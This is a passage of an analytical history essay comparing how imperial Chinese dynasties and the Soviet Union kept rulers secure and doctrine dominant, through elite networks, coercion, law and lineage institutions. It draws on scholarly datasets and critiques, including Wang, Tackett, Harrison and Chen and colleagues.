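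Huang and Yang also report that larger examination systems were associated with longer reigns and fewer depositions in China and some other East Asian countries. This finding draws on more cases than the 13 Chinese averages, but cause and effect could run the other way. A secure ruler found it easier to hold examinations on schedule, and one who lost power within a year or two may never have held any.

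### Wang's "sovereign's dilemma"

Wang offers a different explanation in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022). He thinks the important factor was how leading officials were related to each other and to families in the provinces. Officials connected across the country can strengthen the state, but they can also combine to remove the ruler. Dividing them makes the ruler safer but weakens the state. Wang calls this trade-off the sovereign's dilemma.

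Wang starts from what it costs a family to protect its relatives. A family with relatives in ten provinces needs order in all of them, and it will support a strong state because a central army paid for by taxes is cheaper than ten private militias. A family whose relatives all live in one county can pay for its own militia, and most of the taxes it sends to the capital will benefit others. Wang distinguishes three patterns, summarized here from Tackett's (2024) review of *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* and from Jacobsen in *Book Review*.

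| Network | Ties among leading officials | Their ties to the provinces | Effect | Period, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Close | Spread over many regions | Strong state, vulnerable emperor | Tang |
| Bowtie | Divided into factions | Each faction tied to its own area | Secure emperor, weaker state | Song to the early nineteenth century |
| Ring | Weak | Weak | Local organisations take over the state's work | After the First Opium War (1839–42) |

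Wang measured these patterns from the marriages of major officials, using sources such as tomb inscriptions. One score measures whether marriage joined most of the officials in a single network or left them in separate clusters, and another measures how far apart their in-laws lived. He then compared the scores with tax revenue per head, the length of reigns and the frequency of palace coups.

The late Tang is his main example of a star. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a summary of the book, notes that coups toppled five of the twelve emperors of that period, while China was the world's dominant empire. A rebellion led by the salt merchant Huang Chao then wiped out the aristocracy in the late ninth century, and the Song emperors built a new elite in its place. The Tang had held examinations for more than two centuries by the time of the rebellion, so examinations alone were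 not enough to keep an emperor on his throne. Palace eunuchs, who controlled the main army in the capital and did not need a degree for their posts, were behind several of the coups.

Wang's figures show Chinese emperors becoming safer as their state collected less tax relative to output. According to *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, the smoothed share of rulers deposed by elites fell from about 55% around 1000 to 20% around 1800 in China, and from 46% to 30% in Europe. Chinese taxes fell from about 17% of national output under the Song to about 1% in the late Qing. The direction of these trends is more reliable than the numbers, because estimates of output for these centuries are rough and the 55% starting value is hard to reconcile with the rates in the same data for the Tang (30%) and Northern Song (zero).

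The historian Nicolas Tackett doubts that the Tang elite ever formed a star. He checked a sample of Wang's data and found that it placed many officials' relatives in their clans' home districts, although the great families had nearly all moved to the capital region by the end of the seventh century. In the data, one Luoyang official has ten relatives by marriage in Anping, far to the north-east, but their family had been burying its dead in Luoyang since the middle of that century. Tackett proposes a "bull's eye" instead, in which the leading families married each other in the capital and had no relatives in the provinces.

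This is a serious problem for Wang, because in his theory the aristocrats supported a strong state to protect their scattered relatives. If those relatives lived in the capital, the Tang state must have been strong for some other reason. The error matters less for the other half of the theory, since families concentrated in one or two cities could plot against an emperor at least as easily as scattered ones.

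Tackett also thinks Wang dates the change to local networks too early. Wang places it in the eleventh century, when, he argues, newly risen examination graduates with local ties opposed the chancellor Wang Anshi's reforms. The statistical case for this rests on forty politicians. One of the supposedly local networks stretched over 1,100 kilometres, and Tackett found that supporters of the reforms came more often than opponents from prefectures with many successful candidates (56% against 27%). Most historians put the turn to local marriage in the Southern Song, about a century later.

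The third objection is that the Qing built one of the largest land empires in history in the eighteenth century, which Tackett finds hard to square with the claim that the state had been weakening since the Song. Low taxes may show that local elites were paying for defence and welfare themselves. Those elites also had a stake in the dynasty, since every prefecture had some of its own men in the central government. On this reading, the bowtie held the empire together, much as a federal system might.

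Jacobsen, who admires the book, points out that "bowtie" and "ring" already have other meanings in network science. He also objects to the word "dilemma" because it implies that emperors chose the shape of the elite, when that shape came mostly from slow changes that nobody controlled. This also matters for Huang's argument, because an institution can make rulers safer without any ruler having designed it for that purpose.

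Other critics have asked why the Chinese state kept so many of its institutions and ideas while the elite networks changed shape, and have given more of the credit to Confucian culture. Wang replies that a constant culture cannot explain why emperors were safer in some centuries than in others. He adds that a culture of obedience cannot explain why elites removed more than a quarter of emperors, about the same share as among modern autocrats. He is right about the variation, but networks that changed twice in a thousand years do not explain the continuity his critics are asking about.

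### Who killed Chinese rulers

Wang's *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?* lists how 282 emperors left office between 221 BC and 1911. Of these, 152 (54%) died of natural causes. Elites murdered, deposed or forced out 76 (27%), civil war ended the reigns of 32, and foreign war ended those of seven. The remaining 15 include five murdered by their sons and four poisoned by elixirs. The emperors belonged to 49 dynasties, which lasted 70 years on average, including the many short-lived ones. The Soviet state lasted about as long, at 69 years.

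Violent death was more common in a larger count. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 states from 1046 BC to 1911, including the petty kings of divided periods. It finds that 35.7% of them, about 695, were killed or forced to commit suicide, a rate of 29 for every thousand years of rule. Peasant uprisings account for only 1.4% of these deaths, or about ten. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies were responsible for the rest.

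According to the University of Cambridge, the criminologist Manuel Eisner found about ten murders per thousand years of rule among 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800. The threefold gap exaggerates the difference, since Eisner's figure leaves out deaths in battle, while the Chinese one includes killings by invaders and covers many centuries before 600. But Chen and Lin also conclude that the Chinese rate was generally higher and more volatile than Europe's, though lower than the rate for Islamic sultans.

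The gap mostly disappears if the comparison includes only the 341 emperors of the main dynasties. Charts by Chen and Lin in *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* show the rates at which Chinese and European rulers were killed converging after about 700 and falling together to almost nothing by 1800. The charts also show no lasting rise in the length of Chinese reigns, which averaged about 27 years at the Song peak and about five around the Mongol conquest. From 1000 to 1800 the average reign was mostly between 15 and 18 years in both China and Europe, while in the Islamic world it fell from about 16 to 11.

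European kings became safer without Chinese-style examinations, so the examinations cannot have been necessary for rulers to become safer. Huang and Yang can answer that parliaments had the same effect in Europe. They may be right, but the two trends could also share a cause other than examinations or parliaments.

Succession rules are one possible explanation, and the evidence for them is more direct. Wang finds that emperors who had named an heir were 64% less likely to be deposed. Courtiers who expect to spend most of their careers under the next emperor have less to gain from removing this one, and a son who is sure to inherit can wait. Chinese emperors also had many sons to choose from. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* gives Wang's estimate that, among emperors who relied on hereditary succession, only 45% were succeeded by their eldest son. Mongol rulers, who were partly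 elected, had much shorter reigns than Ming emperors.

Chen and Lin likewise find that rulers who had appointed a successor faced less risk, while those who came to the throne under a regency of ministers or after a predecessor's violent death faced more. Risk also rose with war, drought and flood. These are correlations, and an emperor strong enough to impose an heir was probably safer to begin with.

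### The throne and the doctrine

An emperor's death did not usually endanger the orthodoxy. Courtiers who removed an emperor normally replaced him with a relative, who needed the same officials trained on the same books. Soviet leaders were fairly safe. Of the seven men who led the Party from Lenin to Gorbachev, five died in office of natural causes, a higher share than among Wang's emperors. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 but kept Marxism-Leninism. The ideology lost its official standing under Gorbachev, who survived a coup and lived for another thirty years.

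Changes of dynasty were a greater danger to the doctrine. Zhu Xi's orthodoxy survived two, and protecting emperors from courtiers did little to prevent either. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming in 1368, came from a poor peasant family and rose as a rebel commander. In 1644 another rebel army took Beijing, the last Ming emperor hanged himself, and the Manchus invaded and drove the rebels out. The count of killings is a poor measure of how much peasant revolts mattered, because it weights the last Ming emperor the same as a minor king poisoned by his brother.

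Huang's argument may still help to explain what the victors did next. A new emperor surrounded by the generals who had won him the throne had good reason to want officials without armies or estates. But examinations in law or poetry would have supplied such men just as well, and the Tang and Song did test poetry. The emperor's safety is therefore a reason for keeping examinations, but it does little to explain why they were Confucian. The large number of men who had already studied the Confucian books explains that better.

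Tackett's reading of the bowtie is also more relevant to the doctrine than the length of reigns is. If local elites governed their own districts and had men at court, a new dynasty that kept their schooling and status could govern cheaply through them. No dataset of rulers, however large, can test this, because only two new dynasties had to decide whether to keep Zhu Xi's commentaries.

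## How much each system relied on force

Chinese dynasties governed cheaply through educated local men, but they also flogged, exiled and executed people who broke Confucian rules. The Soviet state shot hundreds of thousands of its citizens in 1937 and 1938, but for most of its later history it relied on warnings and threats to people's careers. Because both systems used force, the use of force alone cannot explain why Confucian orthodoxy lasted longer. The systems differed more in whom they punished and who paid for enforcement.

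### Zhao's "Confucian-Legalist state"

Zhao argues in *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2015) that China was governed by force as well as consent. In his account, Confucian persuasion depended on Legalist punishment, and Confucian teaching made the punishment acceptable.

Legalists had governed China once without Confucian help. In the state of Qin, the minister Shang Yang (died 338 BC) replaced the old aristocracy with ranks that men earned mainly by fighting and farming well. He also registered the population and made neighbours answer for one another's crimes. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, but its empire collapsed within fifteen years. In Zhao's account, the Han emperors learned from this that a state nobody could restrain was unstable. They kept Qin's methods of administration and justified them with Confucian ethics, which gave officials a moral reason to obey the emperor and,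 within limits, to criticise him. Zhao regards even the examinations as half Legalist, because they tested Confucian books but the strict selection and control of officials came from Legalism.

Pines (2016), in *Review of Zhao Dingxin. The Confucian-Legalist State*, objects that later dynasties accommodated local elites more than they subdued them. The Legalists wanted no elite independent of the ruler, while Confucians held that a man became superior through his own moral effort, a standing no ruler could grant or take away. Pines thinks the Confucian view largely won after Qin. Qin's county archives record every subject in detail, but Han registers from two tombs contain implausible ages and numbers of men and women, probably because local officials falsified them to lower their districts' taxes.

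The small size of the later state supports Pines's argument. In *An Ultrastable System*, Jin counts some 20,000 officials in the Qing bureaucracy, or about five for a county of 250,000 people, and estimates central revenue at about 2% of national product. His count excludes the army of roughly 800,000 and the clerks and constables, who might number several hundred in a busy county. Even with them, the Qing could punish individual offenders severely but could not supervise ordinary life.

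Zhao told Sixth Tone that the Legalist part of the system survived the 1911 revolution and has since grown stronger, while the Confucian part lost the examinations and lineages that had sustained it. If he is right, a government's capacity to punish can outlast the doctrine it once protected.

### What Chinese law punished

The Tang code of 653 put lack of filial piety among its ten worst crimes, alongside rebellion, and the Ming and Qing codes kept the list. Under the Qing, a son who struck a parent faced beheading, and one who cursed a parent faced strangulation if the parent complained. A father who beat a disobedient son to death usually faced a nominal hundred blows with a heavy bamboo stick, and no penalty if the son had struck him first. Parents could also ask a magistrate to banish a son who would not obey.

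The law protected the family hierarchy even when doing so made crimes harder to solve. Relatives could hide one another's offences, except for treason and rebellion. A son who reported his father for an ordinary crime faced a hundred blows and three years of penal servitude, even if the accusation was true.

This kind of enforcement required little of the state, which left most of the watching and punishing to parents and acted only when somebody brought a case. The amount of force is also hard to measure, because fathers who beat their sons at home left no record, and the surviving records come mostly from crimes serious enough for Beijing to review.

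The Chinese state punished whole families for political crimes. The Qing code required officials to slice a rebel to death, behead the adult men of his close family, and enslave the women and boys. Committed Confucians could suffer this too. In 1402 a prince seized the throne from his nephew, and the scholar Fang Xiaoru refused to draft the new emperor's proclamation. The emperor killed Fang along with his relatives, students and friends (873 people, by the traditional count). In 1415 the same emperor issued the official collection of Neo-Confucian commentaries for examination candidates. His father, the founder of the Ming, had killed more than 40,000 people in two purges of officials and their associates, according to traditional estimates.

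The Qing also grouped households in tens, hundreds and thousands, and the head of each group had to report crimes and strangers. This was Shang Yang's idea on a larger scale, but it worked much less well because registers went out of date and headmen had little reason to inform on powerful neighbours.

The state repressed religion more systematically. Buddhists and Daoists could worship in approved temples, but the Qing code prescribed strangulation for the leaders of "heterodox" sects, and flogging and exile for their followers. Officials worried most about groups that met in secret and expected a new age, since these could turn into armies. (They also hunted for seditious books occasionally, as in the Qianlong emperor's campaign of the 1770s and 1780s.) Persecution sometimes provoked revolt. In the 1790s officials searching for members of the White Lotus sects extorted money from villagers,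 which helped set off a rebellion that lasted from 1796 to 1804. The government spent over 100 million taels of silver suppressing it, more than two years' ordinary revenue.

The Taiping Rebellion was far bloodier. Historians usually put the dead at 20 to 30 million. The historian Cao Shuji estimates that the seven worst-affected provinces lost about 73 million people, though that figure includes much more than killings. None of these totals shows how many people the Qing killed to protect its doctrine, because most of the victims probably died of hunger and disease, and both sides committed massacres. But the dynasty did kill on a huge scale. Contemporaries reported that the governor executed some 75,000 people in 1855 after a related revolt around Canton.

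Zeng Guofan, the commander who did most to defeat the Taiping, held the highest examination degree. After the regular army failed, he raised a new one in his home province of Hunan, and many of its officers were local scholars. In 1854 he called on educated men to fight on the grounds that the rebels were destroying Confucian temples and overturning the proper relations between ruler and subject and between father and son. Their service shows that people who benefited from the orthodoxy would organise and pay for force when the state could not, although many also had property to defend and may not have fought for the doctrine itself.

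### Soviet terror and what replaced it

The Soviet state did its worst killing twenty years after the revolution. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) used newly opened archives to show that the security police, the NKVD, arrested 1,575,259 people in 1937 and 1938, 87% of them on political grounds. The state shot 681,692 people in those two years, or about one Soviet citizen in 240, compared with 1,118 people in 1936.

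Many of the victims had done nothing against the government. In July 1937 an NKVD order gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, chiefly former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), clergy and criminals. Other operations targeted Poles, Germans and other minorities. The purge also killed or imprisoned much of the Party's elite and many of their relatives.

Soviet camps, labour colonies and prisons held 2,022,976 people on 1 January 1939, and by 1952 the camps and colonies alone held about 2.5 million. Only about a third of camp inmates at the start of 1939 were serving sentences for "counterrevolutionary" offences. The rest included thieves, people without valid papers and a large group the police called "socially harmful", so there was no clear line between political and ordinary prisoners.

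The official figures undercount deaths. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in 1937–38, including those who died in detention or soon after it. Ellman notes that camps released prisoners who were about to die, and that a 1943 instruction required camps to leave these deaths out of their statistics. Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* gives a total of about 5.1 to 5.3 million victims, but its sources count arrests, so anyone arrested twice is counted twice.

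The camps also cost more than they produced, according to Tikhonov in *The End of the Gulag*. In 1951 an official in the ministry that ran them proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners into supervised exile, which he thought would save eight billion roubles a year. His colleagues rejected the idea. But three weeks after Stalin's death in March 1953, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about 1.5 million prisoners, 60% of the total, within three months. It covered almost the same mix of offences as the 1951 proposal, which is why Tikhonov thinks the ministry wanted the amnesty mainly for practical reasons.

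Those who qualified for release included people with sentences of up to five years, pregnant women, minors and the incurably ill, according to *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Most political prisoners had to wait. More than a million inmates stayed behind, and Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes the violent revolts that followed in many camps. Larger releases came after 1956. By 1960 there were 600,000 prisoners, according to research by the archivist Miriam Shprau reported by eesti.ca.

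From the end of the 1950s the security police, now called the KGB, tried to stop dissent before it reached a court. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2023), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, studied KGB files from Lithuania. Officers summoned people who had told political jokes, passed on what they had heard on foreign radio or met foreigners without permission. At these meetings, which the KGB called conversations, people had to admit their mistake and promise not to repeat it. Officers usually did not need violence, because they could influence a person's employer, landlord or university. Some people had to apologise in front of their colleagues, and students could lose their university places. Nazrullaeva and Harrison conclude that the aim was conformity rather than inner loyalty.

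The national figures come from *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (1975), a secret report by KGB head Yuri Andropov to the Party leadership.

| Years | Criminal punishments in KGB cases | Of these, for anti-Soviet agitation | People warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–62 | 5,413 | 1,601 | no central count |
| 1963–66 | 3,251 | 502 | no central count |
| 1967–70 | 2,456 | 381 | 58,298 |
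| 1971–74 | 2,423 | 348 | 63,108 |

From 1967 to 1974, the KGB warned roughly 25 people for every one whom a court punished. Only 150 of the 121,406 people it warned later faced criminal punishment. Andropov took this as proof that warnings worked, but many of these people might never have committed a crime even without a warning. The KGB continued to warn 15,000 to 16,000 people a year until 1985.

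Trials became rare, but sentences remained harsh. In December 1975 the KGB (1975) reported that only 261 people were in labour colonies for anti-Soviet agitation. That figure excludes dissidents confined in psychiatric hospitals or forced abroad. The KGB added that it could not give up prosecutions altogether, because dissidents would only demand more. A few severe sentences made the warnings credible. In Ukraine, police arrested more than 100 intellectuals in 1972. Time's *Soviet Union Crackdown on Dissent* reported that eleven campaigners for national rights there received an average of ten years' hard labour and exile. One of them, Danylo Shumuk, had already spent 28 years in Polish, Nazi and Soviet prisons and camps.

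By the 1970s the Soviet state used far less violence than it had under Stalin, and far less than the Qing had used against the Taiping. But it monitored much more of ordinary life than the Qing could, and it paid for most of that surveillance, which required salaried KGB officers and informers. The Chinese state didn't have to pay fathers to discipline insolent sons, because they did so for their own reasons.

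### Whether force made the Soviet system brittle

The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, more than half its existence. That is long enough to rule out the claim that it could not survive without mass terror, which is the simplest version of the common view that a state that rules by force has no real support and will eventually collapse.

Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, also disputes the idea that repression had driven out consent. Even people who emigrated under Brezhnev, who had less reason than most to praise the system, remained attached to some basic Soviet values. In surveys under Gorbachev, most people favoured a market economy in principle but still wanted state ownership of heavy industry and guaranteed jobs. Supporting Soviet institutions is not the same as believing in Marxism-Leninism, but this support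 makes it hard to argue that fear alone held the country together.

Stalin's terror may have done lasting damage even though the Soviet Union survived for 38 years after his death. People who had lived through 1937 did not need to see another mass shooting to be afraid, so the state may have gone on benefiting from his violence long after it stopped. Some of the harm also came late. Stalin had annexed the Baltic republics in 1940 and deported many of their people. Their independence movements built their case around those events in the late 1980s, and in March 1990 Lithuania became the first Soviet republic to declare independence. Lithuania's KGB had been issuing 119 warnings a year per million people, about twice the national rate of 60. Force may have weakened the union in its outlying republics but not in Russia.

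Force also made it harder for rulers to judge their support, because frightened people conceal their views. Andropov told the Party leadership that political crime had fallen partly because of the country's "moral and political unity". But his officers had warned some 70,000 people in eight years for expressing harmful views, and those warnings could have silenced people without changing their minds. When the KGB traced who had written anonymous anti-Soviet documents in 1975, it attributed only 4.6% of cases to hostile convictions and 12.6% to mental illness. According to a summary published by the Wilson Center, the KGB's 1977 statistics attributed 89.9% of anti-Soviet agitation to foreign radio, harmful books and hostile individuals. These categories left little room for citizens who disliked Soviet life from their own experience of it. Andropov had reason to please his superiors, so his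 report is weak evidence of what he privately thought. The first contested national elections, in March 1989, were a better test of whether Party leaders misjudged their support. Yuri Solovyov, the Party chief of the Leningrad region, stood unopposed and still lost, because most voters crossed out his name.

### Whether it fell because force was relaxed

The opposite claim is that force had kept the Soviet system stable, and that the system fell because Gorbachev stopped using force. The dates fit this claim well. Gorbachev began freeing political prisoners in large numbers in 1987, KGB warnings fell to a few hundred a year by 1989, and the state collapsed in 1991.

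Harrison gives the most careful version of this argument, for the economy. He models a dictator who wants hard work from people who would rather take it easy. In its simplest form, the system is stable if the dictator can find a reward *r* that satisfies

*e* − *p* < *r* < *f* + *s* − *m*

where *e* is what hard work costs the worker, *p* is the penalty for slacking, *f* is the extra output from hard work, *s* is what workers would steal if nobody watched, and *m* is the cost of watching them (the cost that automated policing would most obviously reduce). The left side is the least that will make people work, and the right side is the most that the dictator can afford to pay.

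Suppose, with invented numbers, that *e* is 10, *p* is 6, *f* is 9, *s* is 2 and *m* is 4. Any reward between 4 and 7 will work. If workers stop believing in the penalty, the least they will accept rises from 4 to 10, but the most the dictator can pay is still 7. No reward works any longer, even though only the workers' expectations have changed.

Harrison thinks this is roughly what happened in the summer of 1989. The costs of watching, punishing and rewarding a better-educated workforce had been rising for decades, and the state's reputation for ruthlessness had hidden its weakness. Then workers went on strike on an unprecedented scale, and the government made concessions instead of punishing them. Output grew slowly through 1989 but began to collapse in 1990, and real incomes fell by a third in four years.

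The order of events supports Harrison's account, as does the improvement in effort for a few years after Andropov, the new Soviet leader, tightened labour discipline in 1983. But in the late 1980s the government also printed money to cover a growing deficit, trade between the republics broke down, newspapers published facts that undermined the official history, and voters gained a real choice of candidates. Harrison argues that none of the economic causes explains such a sudden collapse on its own. With only one collapse to study, however, nobody can separate the effect of the unpunished strikes from the rest. His model also concerns why people worked, and is of little help in judging whether they believed the doctrine.

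Relaxing force did not always bring collapse. Between 1953 and 1960 the number of Soviet prisoners fell by about three-quarters, and the Party stayed firmly in power. But it was still willing to kill people who challenged it openly. In June 1962 soldiers fired on striking workers and their supporters in Novocherkassk, killing about 25, and courts later had seven more people executed. The contrast with the Party's concessions in 1989 suggests that its hold on power depended more on how people expected it to respond to open defiance than on how many people it imprisoned. However, this compares only two periods, and the country was also much poorer and growing faster in the first.

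Gorbachev did not give up force completely either. Soviet troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 100 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. Georgia and Lithuania left the union anyway. Defenders of the claim can reply that these attacks were too isolated to restore fear, but they may also have come too late, after people had learned how many others shared their views.

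Gorbachev and his allies thought socialism could win more support with less fear. If they relaxed the use of force because their own beliefs had changed, weaker policing was partly a result of the doctrine's decline as well as a cause of it. By August 1991, even leaders who wanted to use force could not rely on troops to obey. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed in three days.

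The timing of the Qing's fall is also weak evidence of its cause. In 1905, the year it ended the examinations, the court also abolished death by slicing and the punishment of criminals' relatives, and the dynasty fell less than seven years later. Milder law probably does not explain the revolutionary recruitment that Bai and Jia measured, because the penalties changed equally everywhere, while recruitment changed more in some places than in others. The dynasty was still executing revolutionaries in 1911. It fell after soldiers of its new army mutinied at Wuchang that October and most of the southern provinces joined them.

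## How lineages carried Confucian teaching

Most people in imperial China never sat an examination, and the state was too small to supervise their households. They learned Confucian duties at home and, increasingly from the Song dynasty, in lineages, which turned those duties into regular ceremonies, written rules and shared property. *Hedging desperation* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2024) describes Confucianism before the Song as a way of life for aristocrats and other elites that had little effect on ordinary people. Over the next few centuries, scholars adapted it for commoners, with encouragement from the state but little state funding.

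### The Song reforms

Zhu Xi wrote the standard guide to family rites, translated into English as *Chu Hsi's Family Rituals* (1991), which uses an older spelling of his name. It covers initiations, weddings, funerals and sacrifices to ancestors. He simplified ceremonies that the classics had described for nobles, for example by cutting the six stages of a wedding to three. In *Technics and Civilization in Late Imperial China*, Bray (2019) quotes his first instruction, written in about 1169, that a man building a house should begin with an offering hall to the east of the main room. There the family kept wooden tablets for four generations of ancestors. The head of the household greeted them every morning and told them about births, journeys and official appointments. If the house caught fire, he had to save the tablets before his valuables.

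These rites took time and money, but they let a farmer mark a marriage or a death with much the same ceremony as an official. Relatives stood and bowed in order of generation, age and sex, which taught everyone their rank. In his manual, Zhu Xi told families to keep Buddhist services out of funerals, but many hired monks anyway. In *Confucianism and Family Rituals in Imperial China*, Ebrey attributes the influence of the manual and its dozens of revisions to general respect for literature, the early spread of printing and the lack of an organised church.

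Genealogies defined who belonged to a lineage. Before the Song, aristocrats had used them to prove their rank. In the eleventh century the scholars Ouyang Xiu and Su Xun published simpler models that commoners could copy, and after 1368 the Ming government encouraged lineages to add rules with rewards and punishments. Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Internal Conflict, Elite Action, and State Failure*, note that a lineage was expected to update its genealogy about every three generations, and that poorer ones often could not afford to. A man listed in the genealogy could claim help from his relatives, but elders could remove the name of anyone who disgraced the lineage.

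The model for shared property was the estate that the official Fan Zhongyan founded for his relatives in Suzhou in 1050. The usual figure for his gift is 1,000 *mu*, or about 140 acres, though Chen and colleagues put it at 1,000 acres. Every member aged five or over received a rice ration and winter cloth. The estate also helped pay for funerals and weddings, even a daughter's second wedding, which later Confucians would have disapproved of. In return, members had to leave the land intact, and later rules stopped them from renting it themselves.

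Fan's model did not work everywhere. McDermott's *The Emergence of the Ancestral Hall as a Financial Institution* finds that by the thirteenth century at the latest, lineages using it were struggling to solve the food shortages and quarrels that had led them to adopt it. Ming lineages, in a much more commercial economy, did better by using ancestral halls as financial institutions.

These halls were larger than the offering hall in Zhu Xi's manual, which served a single household. Early Ming rules limited them to families of high rank. According to *The Ability and Authority of Servants in a Ming Lineage Plan*, the historian David Faure argues that the sixteenth-century official Huo Tao persuaded the emperor to let families of lower social standing build them too. Huo also helped dissolve monasteries in Guangdong, and powerful families profited. The rules he wrote for his own lineage covered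 farmland, granaries, taxes, food, clothing, drunkenness, weddings and the behaviour of children.

Lineage members had to attend sacrifices at the hall and accept the elders' judgment in disputes. They usually took home a share of the sacrificial meat, which elders could withhold as punishment. Chen and colleagues add that regular meetings helped relatives notice anyone who took help without contributing.

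Richer lineages hired teachers for their members' sons. Fan's estate began to help with examination expenses in 1073. A boy who received this support had to study, and if he succeeded, his relatives expected him to give land to the estate and speak for them to officials.

Village compacts extended the same approach to neighbours who were not related. In 1076 the Lü brothers of Lantian, in the north-west, drew up a voluntary compact whose members promised to encourage good conduct, correct one another's faults, observe proper manners and help in emergencies such as fire, theft and illness. Members met every month, recorded good and bad behaviour, and could expel persistent offenders. Zhu Xi revised the text, and Ming and Qing officials later used compacts to spread government teaching. In 1670 the Kangxi emperor issued sixteen maxims, beginning with respect for parents and elder brothers,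 and local officials had to arrange readings twice a month. In many places these readings became a formality. Villagers had less reason to attend because the readings offered only instruction, while the original compact had also offered help.

### Fathers and rulers

Confucian texts present obedience at home as training for obedience to the state. In the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple You Ruo says that people who respect their parents and elder brothers seldom defy their superiors, and that people who don't defy their superiors never start rebellions. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short book that many children learned by heart, teaches that a man can transfer the devotion he owes his father to his ruler. People called the county magistrate their "father-and-mother official". So even a villager who rarely saw an official could picture the emperor's authority as a larger version of his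 father's.

Fathers and elders had their own reasons to teach Confucian values, which supported their control over sons, wives and property. The courts also enforced that control. The examinations gave lineages a further reason. Most candidates failed, so a household that paid for one son's studies took a large risk. A lineage that supported boys from several households was more likely to produce at least one graduate, who could then use his access to the magistrate to protect them all. Unlike the household rites, this support for Confucian study depended on the examinations, since lineages would have funded other subjects if the state had examined those instead.

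Legalists thought family loyalty threatened the state. *Han Feizi*, a Legalist work of the third century BC, tells of a soldier who ran away from three battles because he had an old father to support. Confucius supposedly recommended him for promotion. Han Fei concluded that a dutiful son could be a disloyal subject.

Later dynasties accepted some conflict between duty to family and service to the state. An official whose father or mother died normally had to leave his post for 27 months of mourning, even if the court needed him. In 1577, the emperor allowed the chief minister Zhang Juzheng to stay in office after his father's death. Several officials protested, and the emperor had them beaten. The rule that let relatives hide one another's crimes was a similar concession to family duty.

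There is no direct evidence that boys who obeyed their fathers became more loyal subjects. It is clearer that a new dynasty did not have to rebuild the family part of the system. Fathers had the same authority and estates earned the same rents under the Qing as under the Ming. Confucians also taught obedience to rulers in general, so their teaching could serve a new dynasty once most people accepted that the dynasty had Heaven's mandate. Dincecco and Wang cite a case from 1651, when the Qing suppressed a peasant rebellion and convinced landowners that they "could and should work as partners with the alien dynasty".

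### Lineages as insurance

People had a practical reason to stay on good terms with their lineage if it would feed them in a famine. Chen and colleagues tested whether lineages fed their members by studying cannibalism, which local histories recorded as evidence of how bad a disaster had been. They found 1,810 recorded instances between 1368 and 1911, including 242 in 1640, during the drought and civil war that preceded the fall of the Ming.

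The main analysis covers 267 prefectures from 1470 to 1910, decade by decade. It measures the strength of lineages by the number of genealogies compiled per 100,000 people, and compares how much cannibalism rose during droughts in prefectures with many genealogies and in those with few. The comparison allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for population density and war. Leaving out some smaller terms, the result is

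extra instances per 100,000 people = *D* × (0.445 − 0.213 × *C*)

where *D* is the share of years in the decade with exceptional drought and *C* is the logarithm of genealogy density. In a prefecture with no recorded genealogies (*C* = 0), one year of exceptional drought in ten adds about 0.045 instances. This is slightly more than the average for a whole decade, 0.04. Where *C* is 1, the same drought adds about 0.023, or 48% less. Chen and colleagues describe this as the effect of doubling the number of genealogies, but a full step on a logarithmic scale is nearer to a tripling. The effect of doubling is therefore a third at most.

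Most genealogies come from the south-east, while most of the cannibalism happened in the drier north. Drought may simply have done less harm in the south-east, where farmers had more water and merchants could bring in grain. But the pattern holds when the northern provinces are left out, with one step in *C* reducing the effect of drought by 54%. It also holds after adjusting for government relief, foreign trade and the arrival of maize and sweet potatoes.

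Chen and colleagues also used an instrument, the number of people in each prefecture who had known or corresponded with Zhu Xi in the twelfth century. His friends and students helped to spread lineage organisation, and droughts centuries later could not have affected where they lived. With this method, 10% more genealogies reduced drought-related cannibalism by about 7%, compared with 5% in the main analysis. They assume that Zhu Xi's influence grew steadily over time. Commerce in the south-east was also growing, so markets may explain some of the effect.

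The help most likely came from lineage land. Around 1911, lineages owned or managed about 6% of farmland in the average prefecture and as much as 41% in one. Prefectures with more genealogies had more of this land, and less cannibalism during Qing droughts. This fits the insurance explanation, but the study cannot separate the effect of the land from the effects of other things strong lineages did, such as lending money or digging irrigation channels.

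Lineages helped in ordinary years as well. Zhiwu Chen and his co-authors studied private loans from 1911 to 1936. Their research, as summarised by Chen and colleagues, found lower interest rates and more lending between relatives where lineages were strong. They also argue that lineages held back the growth of formal finance. If so, people had fewer alternatives to borrowing from relatives, and therefore more to lose by breaking the lineage's rules.

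### Whether Confucian counties rebelled less

Hunger also led to revolt, but Confucian teaching may have made this less likely. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, studied peasant rebellions under the Qing from 1651 to 1910. Crop failures made rebellion more likely, but the effect was significantly smaller in counties with more Confucian temples and more widows officially honoured for refusing to remarry. Kung and Ma attribute this to Confucianism's emphasis on subordination and peace.

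The evidence comes from 107 counties in Shandong, Confucius's home province, so it may not apply to the rest of China. Rebellions were also rare, occurring in only 0.44% of county-years, or about 125 cases, by Chen and colleagues' count.

The more difficult problem is that temples and widows may not measure belief in Confucian teaching. The temples were part of the state cult. A county with more temples may have had more devout people, but it may also have had a more active magistrate, richer landowners or better access to grain and troops. Any of these could have prevented a revolt even if nobody believed in the teaching. Peace could also have led to more temples, since peaceful counties had more money and time to build them.

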